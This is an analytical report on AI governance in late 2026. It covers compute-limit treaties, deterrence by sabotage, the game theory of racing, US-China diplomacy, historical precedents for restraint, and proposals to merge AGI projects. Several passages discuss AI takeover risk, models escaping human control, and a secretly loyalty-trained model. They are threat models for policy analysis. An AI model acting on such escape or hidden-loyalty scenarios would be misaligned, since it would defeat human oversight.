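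The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, because developers could otherwise keep improving the powerful models they already had.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This low threshold follows from the training limit. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 operations, whereas 1,600 would take 18 days. Inspectors could therefore tolerate many undetected tiny clusters, as long as nobody connected a large number of them.

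Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, such as work on more efficient training, which does both. The coalition would look for such research using intelligence services, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a dozen people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. The ban would also stop some useful research, including work that makes ordinary AI models cheaper.

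Enforcement would start with measures such as trade restrictions. If any state, including one outside the treaty, still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by force.

If the treaty worked, no frontier project could continue in its present form. The treaty goes much further than the pacing plans of Amodei and OpenAI, which would let companies advance as their safeguards improved. Scher and colleagues think their limits would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that new methods could weaken them and that the political will doesn't exist. The task has become harder since then, because companies have trained many more models above the limit and copies of the open-weight ones are on computers all over the world.

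### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states could restrain each other without a treaty. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they have a strong reason to stop it. They could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres or their power supply. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

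Suppose that a project costs C, would be worth V if it succeeded, and has a probability p of being sabotaged. A state that cares only about these figures is deterred if

V(1 − p) < C, which means p > 1 − C/V

If an AGI project has a cost of 20 and a value of 100, rivals need an 80% chance of successful sabotage to deter it. If the value is 1,000, they need 98%. The more decisive states think AGI will be, the more they want to sabotage each other's projects and the harder it is to deter them from pursuing their own. Threatening retaliation beyond the project lowers the required probability but makes war more likely.

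Rivals also have to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that is about to produce a dominant AI may look like any other. States may sabotage it too late, or attack a commercial data centre that posed no threat. A developer could make itself less vulnerable to sabotage by spreading its work over many sites or keeping copies of its models. MIRI's treaty has some of the same problems because it also ultimately relies on force, but its members would have agreed limits and inspectors who could tell them when someone had crossed one.

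### The case against racing

Both plans assume that states want to be first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether they should. They reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some rival is racing or is likely to.

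On these assumptions, AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out most of the danger. A race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control over AI, misuse by the winner and a preventive war by the side that expected to lose, and the winner would face these risks too. They also doubt that being first would bring complete domination.

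To see how this could change the game, suppose that a race by one side costs both of them 2 in added danger, and a race by both costs each of them 3. (These costs are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that only the order of such payoffs matters.)

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, with the danger included | Rival races, with the danger included |
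|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

With the danger included, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. A state that thinks its rival will race with probability p expects a payoff of 3 − 5p from holding back and 2 − 3p from racing, so it should hold back if p is below 50%. Evidence about the rival's intentions can therefore change the state's best choice, which it could not do in the prisoner's dilemma.

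That evidence is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear that American efforts to win could provoke it into doing so. The strongest counterargument may be that safety researchers need advanced AI to study, so slowing down would also delay their work. The argument against racing is also unlikely to persuade a government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny, because the added losses in the table would then be close to zero.

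### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

By early December, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit it. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two governments and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

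The two governments had scheduled their next exchange for November, but it isn't clear whether it took place. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials had yet to settle the details of the incident channel when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't affect how anyone develops it.

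On the same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had announced the new chip rule, which China's foreign ministry said violated understandings between the two countries. The United States is asking China to be open about accidents while trying to slow Chinese developers down, and that effort may well undermine the request. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

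Other governments have promised more. On 9 November nine of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down even during training. The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The text does not limit computing power or speed.

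BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call, and that nobody had explained how its promises would be enforced. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks enforcement power.

More countries may sign a statement on AI if its wording is weak. In February 2026 the United States and China joined 84 other countries in a statement in New Delhi calling for trustworthy AI. It contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The same month, a summit in Spain offered 20 principles on military AI that were more concrete, though also not binding. Only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did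 not, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

Britain wants to try again through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" that would keep humans in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use for the public good. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for his own summit in November 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He will also need the support of Trump, who has just rejected global regulation.

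The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it became law, it would halt the most advanced work at every frontier developer, but the Chinese developers behind them could continue.

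### Four attempts at restraint

People have sometimes stopped technologies that powerful groups wanted, although those who think AGI is inevitable often claim this has never happened.

| Case | What the limit covered | How outsiders could notice cheating | How much people wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Possession by any member state except five | Reactors, enrichment plants and missing nuclear material | A lot, though some could rely on an ally's weapons | Nine nuclear states |
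| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | All development, production and stockpiling | Few signs, since a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory | A lot, at least in the Soviet military | A huge secret programme |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments, until scientists had assessed the risks | Publications, grant reports and colleagues | A lot, but a short delay cost little | No known violation, then safety rules |
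| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Births from cloned or edited embryos, in many countries | Clinic staff and the child's DNA | Not much so far | No confirmed clone and three edited children |

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had tested them by then, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. American security guarantees probably mattered as much. When South Korea and Taiwan began working towards a bomb, the United States used their dependence on it to make them stop. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them.

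The system has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's secret programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Kennedy's figure isn't a reliable estimate of what would have happened without a treaty, since he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Still, the number of nuclear states stayed far below what many informed people expected. But the existing powers kept building weapons, and the world's stockpile roughly doubled after 1963, to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

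AI resembles nuclear weapons in its military value and its need for scarce materials and large facilities, which suggests that governments could keep most countries out of frontier development if the leading powers agreed to. The comparison offers less hope of stopping the leading powers themselves, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. AI is also harder to monitor because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it can't be counted like planes or missiles. A thief could copy a stolen model indefinitely, which isn't possible with a warhead. Companies also earn billions of dollars from AI, while only governments buy nuclear weapons.

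The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then expanded its programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

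This case is the clearest warning against an AI treaty that relies on signatures. AI has the same dual-use problem, because research that improves a coding assistant can also improve a weapon. Secret work on algorithms would be about as hard to detect as work on anthrax, but large training runs would be easier to find because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Pasechnik's defection also supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, though he left 17 years after the convention opened for signature, and a delay that long would be far too late for AI.

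In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten fellow scientists asked researchers to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments that put new genes into bacteria, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a set of precautions, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its grants. In 1977, after laboratories had begun competing to clone the insulin gene, a team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the institutes had not yet approved.

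AI also has a small number of leading laboratories, and many of their researchers have called for pacing. But the 1974 pause lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and affected academics who mostly depended on the same source of money. No single funder has that power over AI companies. The case shows that scientists can delay promising work when they expect to resume it soon, but not that they would give it up.

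Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, made human cloning seem close, and dozens of countries banned it. No one has proved that a cloned child exists. The norm against editing embryos was weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create twin girls with edited genes, and a third child followed. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other researcher has openly repeated the experiment, although at least two American start-ups began working towards embryo editing in 2025.

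Cloning is risky, and most people who want a child have better options, so the bans deprive them of little. Restricting AI models would deprive people of more, because hundreds of millions already use them. The restrictions on cloning and gene editing apply mainly to births, and scientists have gone on cloning animals and editing embryos in the laboratory. A comparable rule for AI might ban certain uses while allowing capabilities research to continue. As with gene editing, insiders may know about an AI violation long before the authorities do.

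### Why the surviving cases are a biased sample

These four cases can't show how often restraint works, because historians and campaigners tend to remember attempts that produced a treaty or a famous conference. Far fewer people remember the 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which didn't prevent the bombing of cities from the air. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control never took effect.

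Even moderately selective memory can make restraint look much more effective than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 40 attempts to limit a technology succeeded. If writers remember eight of the successes but only six of the 30 failures, restraint appears to work 57% of the time, although the true rate is 25%.

Some successes are missing from the historical record too. If officials quietly refused to fund a dangerous line of research, or scientists decided not to start it, they may have left no trace of the decision. This would make restraint look less common than it is. Nobody knows whether such cases outnumber the forgotten failures.

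The historical record is also biased because it can't include failures that destroyed civilisation. People can study the nuclear case only because the weapons that remained didn't do so. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. If he had fired it, there might be no one left to count nine nuclear states and call the treaty a success. A limit on AI that failed badly enough would also be missing from the record.

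## Combining efforts into one project

Most agreements and controls would leave several AGI projects running under common rules. Combining the projects would reduce their number directly, whether they merged or a government closed all but one. According to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), one of the possible endgames Sam Altman described in October 2026 was a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

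OpenAI's published position is different. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes proposals that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made or endorsed in the same week, none of which involved a merger. Most of the detailed plans for a single project come from people outside the leading companies.

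### Owners, votes and rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a more selective consortium, led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom prefers companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. Many people support a national project, but they have not agreed on a plan.

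| Design | Owner | Who decides | Who may use the result | How it keeps out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, or companies working for it | That government | The government and whoever it allows | Licences at home and chip controls abroad |
| MAGIC | Member states | Member states, by rules yet to be agreed | All member states, after safety checks | A ban on advanced training everywhere else |
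| Intelsat for AGI | The United States (52%), other countries and private investors | Countries, mostly according to their shares | Members, and other countries that obey the training limit | A training limit, and no AI trade with countries that break it |
| Open global investment, one company | Shareholders worldwide | Its board and shareholders, within the host country's laws | Customers, if the host government permits | Takeovers, subsidies and restrictions on competitors |
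| Open global investment, several companies | Shareholders worldwide | Each company's board and shareholders, within the same laws | Customers, if the host government permits | It doesn't |

### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national project. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by about 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has formally recommended one. It also claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory.

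A national project could pool many chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The run would use thousands of times as much compute as GPT-4's training did, and would happen about two years earlier than otherwise expected. Epoch made the estimate when AI training hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion, so the totals are out of date.

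A government could own part of every AI company and leave them competing, so public ownership doesn't require a single project. American politicians and commentators are arguing about ownership more than about mergers. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) criticised Republicans for taking government stakes in private companies. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) made a left-wing case for public ownership. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed both government ownership and central management.

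*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* questions whether national security requires a government takeover. Governments would fight to control AGI if it were a single oracle and army, but if it's an input to thousands of products, the armed forces can keep their own uses secret while companies sell the same underlying AI to everyone else.

### The MAGIC proposal

MAGIC's member states would ban all other organisations from training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty. Cloud-computing providers would have to enforce the ban. Since that wouldn't cover companies with their own data centres, the plan also depends on states tracking chips and restricting exports to countries that break the rules or refuse to join.

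The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would then increase their capability slowly, stopping whenever it could no longer prove them safe. The plan would therefore change the pace and direction of research as well as the number of projects. Members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to start with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

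They want the site to be cut off from the internet, with researchers working in separate compartments and promising not to do similar work elsewhere after they leave. They admit such secrecy could slow safety research and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They do not address whether countries would agree to the ban.

A more basic problem is that moving models above the limit to an international laboratory doesn't make them safe if they might escape human control. MAGIC helps only if its staff are much better than today's companies at recognising danger and much more willing to stop.

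*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide cap on the computing power used for training. A later proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, builds on deterrence by sabotage. It would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's consortium would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making chips. China could join later. Members would need the consortium's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, 1,000 times MAGIC's limit. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

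Companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI would do the work under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because he wants the consortium to be far enough ahead to pause when it needs to.

The United States would control routine decisions but need allies for major ones, such as when to release a model or what values it should follow. A major decision would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The vote requirement could be a weak check. Private investors can buy up to 23% of the equity but can't vote. If they bought all of it and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The founders' approval would then be the only check, and MacAskill's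 draft treaty doesn't include that requirement.

He also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The consortium would encrypt each model's weights (the values it has learned) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. MacAskill isn't sure this is technically feasible. Even if it is, a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy the model then.

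The United States would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips from the arrangement. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States went ahead alone. MacAskill thinks that such threats are far from likely today, but that governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable, although he worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

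### Open global investment

In the single-company version of Bostrom's proposal, foreign governments and private investors would own much of an American "AGI Corp", perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Class A shares would have one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000, and the founders or cooperating governments might receive the class C shares. If 900 of every 1,000 shares were class A, 99 were class B and one was class C, the class C share would have 1,000 of the 2,890 votes, or 35%, but only 0.1% of the profits.

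The American government could help AGI Corp by subsidising it, waiving antitrust law so that the company could buy its competitors, or refusing to license anyone else. The government could also stop AGI Corp from releasing a dangerous model. AGI Corp could make itself harder for the government to confiscate by spreading its data centres over several countries and giving foreign governments a shared power to switch them off.

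Bostrom thinks a project owned by shareholders around the world would be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans, and is probably between 0.90 and 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. Both are extremely unequal, and the comparison ignores anything an American project might give to people abroad.

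He doesn't say whether one company would be better than several. The version with several companies is close to what already exists, and closer now than when he wrote the paper in June 2025, because Anthropic has since gone public. But it wouldn't reduce the number of projects.

### Racing within the West and with China

The most detailed comparison of one Western AGI project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can compete too and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivalry can also lead to a "race to the top" on safety, for instance when companies scrutinise each other's models.

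Regulation has made little progress since then. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement. A merger looks better if the alternative is several poorly regulated companies, especially because the race models suggest that even one rival can be dangerous.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could extend the American lead and leave more time for a pause. If three equal companies merged while the largest training runs were growing fourfold each year, tripling the computing power would equal about 0.8 years of growth (ln 3/ln 4). An eight-month lead would then become about 17 or 18 months, assuming that progress depends only on the size of training runs. If Chinese companies responded with a similar merger, the lead would return to eight months.

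Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could, however, slow the merged project's innovation. China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also refuse to pause, however large the lead was.

Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects would probably make racing with China worse. Their argument is weaker if Chinese developers can't respond effectively, and they would probably struggle to because they have much less computing power. They could still copy the merged project's work if it sold access to its models or failed to protect the weights.

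### Securing one set of weights

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Suppose each of three laboratories has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. Merging the laboratories into one project with the same 10% risk would reduce that chance to 10%.

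But spies could focus on one project and would have more reason to attack it. In this example, the merger makes theft less likely only if the merged project's risk of theft stays below 27%. Its size could also make it vulnerable. If each of the three laboratories has 1,000 employees who could leak its weights, a merged one may have 3,000 who could leak the weights of a single, more advanced model. Restricting access, as MAGIC would, reduces that danger but makes it harder for researchers to work together.

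Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these effects would make theft more or less likely overall. They think a merger would do more to stop criminals and less capable states than to stop China, which has the resources to mount a serious attack and would be even more determined.

One argument for a single project is that several laboratories are only as secure as the weakest, because a thief can take a nearly equal model from a careless company instead of attacking a careful one. Hadshar and Davidson, however, expect the government to require every company to meet the same high standard. They acknowledge that they aren't security experts, and that good enough protection might be possible only for a single project.

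### What separate projects can check

Their main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. If all the leading developers merged, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to expose misconduct and a competitive reason to do so. The merged project could keep its best models for itself without losing customers to competitors. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president would have fewer projects to supervise.

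At worst, a small group could use such a project to take over the country. Someone inside might secretly train an AI model to be loyal to a particular person, and competitors with similar models would be most likely to discover it. But companies can't normally inspect models that a rival hasn't released. Several companies could also cooperate with the same would-be dictator, although that would require persuading or deceiving more people.

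A single project could have its own safeguards. The law might require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than competition, because a company that ignores its competitors loses business, while a project with enormous power might be able to break its rules without consequences. Lawfare adds that a secret, centralised project would damage public trust, just as nuclear power lost trust partly because of its association with nuclear weapons.

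### A tentative judgment against merging

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. Their best guess is that it would be harmful, because it would greatly concentrate power and do little to prevent an AI takeover or a Chinese victory. They call this guess very uncertain and say it could easily be wrong if, for example, regulation fails to restrain separate companies or someone designs a single project with reliable checks.

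Whether a merger is worthwhile depends largely on how likely an AI takeover is. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, and say that many people put it higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger reduces the risk of takeover by a quarter but raises the risk of dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes are about equally bad. If the risk of takeover starts at 8%, the merger reduces it by two points and does more harm than good. If it starts at 40%, the merger reduces it by ten points and is worthwhile.

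MacAskill views an international project more favourably than they do, but the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Several of his safeguards are meant to prevent one country from controlling AGI, which is a large part of what worries them.

They reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs push towards fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. A leading project that automated its own research might pull far ahead. To prevent that, a government could require the project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best one.

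They are more interested in arrangements that combine features of both. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models close to its best. Alternatively, companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either arrangement would preserve some competition, but whoever ran the central project or body would still have a lot of power.

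### Fewer chances of a dangerous system

A simpler argument for merging, which the analysis gives little attention, is that each project adds another chance of disaster. One dangerous AI may be enough to cause a disaster if it can do irreparable damage before other systems or people contain it. On this view, several independent projects are no safer than several independent owners of nuclear weapons.

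The danger comes from the models, and merging projects might not reduce their number. Three laboratories that each train four models a year produce 12, and a merged laboratory with all their chips could produce as many. It would be safer only if it trained fewer risky models or tested them better. Sharing information would probably help, because a warning in one team could reach the others immediately. But if the managers ignored the warning, no other equally advanced project would exist to prove them wrong.

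Merging might also slow capabilities research, which some people who fear AGI would consider its greatest benefit. They can point to fusion, where research has concentrated for decades on one kind of reactor, the tokamak, and progress has been slow. But research may have concentrated on tokamaks because fusion reactors are so difficult and expensive that few countries could afford to try many designs. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, though its speed probably came more from its budget than from absorbing Britain's smaller programme.

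A slower project would give safety and security researchers more time to prepare for each level of capability. If a merged project used its extra chips to go faster, they would have less time, unless it later used its lead to pause. Counting a larger lead as a safety benefit is therefore misleading without considering how fast the project advanced to gain it.

### Getting from several projects to one

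Companies might refuse to merge even if they all believed it would be safer. This can happen if they are overconfident, so that their estimates of their own chances of winning a race add up to well over 100%. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it, and that a race between three companies has a 30% chance of catastrophe while a merged project has a 10% chance. The race is then worth 70 in total and the merger 90. A company that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning the race will want at least 28 to give it up. Three such companies want 84, which the merged project can provide. But if each thinks its chance is 45%, they want 94.5, and no division of the 90 will satisfy them all.

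Negotiations could also speed up the race they were meant to end. Suppose the merged project is worth 300 and three companies will divide it in proportion to their computing power when they sign. Each starts with ten units and can buy more for 5 each. If one buys an eleventh unit, its share rises from 33.3% to 35.5%, a gain of about 6.5, which is more than the unit's price. The others have the same incentive, so all three keep buying until each has about 13.3 units. Their shares are then equal again, but together they have spent 50. If the shares depended on whose model was best, the companies would have a similar reason to rush training and skip safety tests.

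They could avoid this by basing the shares on computing power at some date before the talks began. Companies that had improved since then, as Google did in late 2026, would object. MacAskill's fixed percentages also remove the incentive for countries, but not for the American companies, which would still compete for the consortium's contracts. It may be easiest to agree before anyone knows who will lead, and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was an early attempt to do so.

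The merged project would then have to stop new rivals from appearing. Researchers who disliked its plans could leave, and investors have been willing to fund such people. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs that started within two years and raised a combined $23 billion. MAGIC's contracts would forbid researchers from joining or founding a similar project, but California, where several of the leading companies are based, generally doesn't enforce such agreements. A licensing law would be harder to evade. But if lawmakers announced it long in advance, companies might hurry to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

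Foreign governments are harder to stop, and they might start or speed up their own projects as soon as merger talks became public. Bostrom hopes that letting them buy shares would make them less desperate to compete, but admits that this wouldn't be enough today to make America's rivals give up. MacAskill would offer countries that obey the training limit a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Those countries would have to trust the consortium to keep its promise after it had built AGI, when they would have little power to enforce it. The original Intelsat didn't keep out rivals either, as the Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik and several other countries launched their own satellites. Intelsat could operate alongside them, but a rival AGI project would put MAGIC or MacAskill's consortium back in a race.

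## How research directions lead to important discoveries

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged, three frontier projects would become one, but the number of research methods they tried could rise or fall. The merged project might put everyone to work on its managers' favourite idea. It might also have the money to test ideas that none of the three companies could justify alone. The effect of fewer projects on discovery depends on how different the projects' methods are, and on whether others would have made the same discoveries anyway.

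### Trying several methods and dropping the weak ones

In the 1950s economists at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, studied when it made sense to pay for competing designs of the same weapon. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that competing designs were most clearly worth funding when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. The Air Force could then start several designs and drop the weak ones before the work became expensive.

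Nelson (1961) illustrated this with a new fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the example again. Building and testing a prototype takes $10 million and 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a poor design only if it has no good one.

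| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

A second prototype saves money as well as time, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%. If delay costs $1 million a month, three prototypes are best.

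Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, which is to build one prototype at a time and start another only if the last one was poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the work takes 65.7 months on average. On these figures, going one at a time is best if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. The case for parallel research therefore depends partly on how urgent the work is. An agreement that slowed the AI race would reduce what laboratories lose by waiting, so they could test more of their ideas one after another.

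AI developers can follow Nelson's advice fairly easily, since they usually try new ideas on small models before paying for a large training run. But the early stage also has to reduce the uncertainty substantially, according to RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. Tests on small models don't always do that, because some methods help only large models. A laboratory that dropped everything that failed at a small scale would miss those methods.

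A single project can also research several approaches in parallel. In 1942, Scherer writes, the United States backed five ways of producing the explosive material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it took four into production. Opinions about which was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved too difficult, and the government cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. Centrifuges eventually became the preferred method of poorer countries.

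### Variety and the number of projects

If each method has a 20% chance of success and the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of n methods works is 1 − 0.8^n. That gives 20% for one method, 49% for three, 67% for five and 89% for ten. But if projects using the same method always succeed or fail together, ten projects that share two methods have only a 36% chance, the same as two projects with different methods and less than three projects with three different methods.

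That last condition is too strict, because a project can use a sound method and still fail for reasons specific to that project. In the right-hand column below, each method has a 40% chance of being sound, and a project using a sound method succeeds half the time, so any one project still has a 20% chance of success.

| How ten projects divide up | Projects sharing a method succeed or fail together | Half the projects fail even with a sound method |
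|---|---|---|
| All use one method | 20% | 40% |
| Two methods, five projects each | 36% | 62% |
| Five methods, two projects each | 67% | 83% |
| Ten methods | 89% | 89% |

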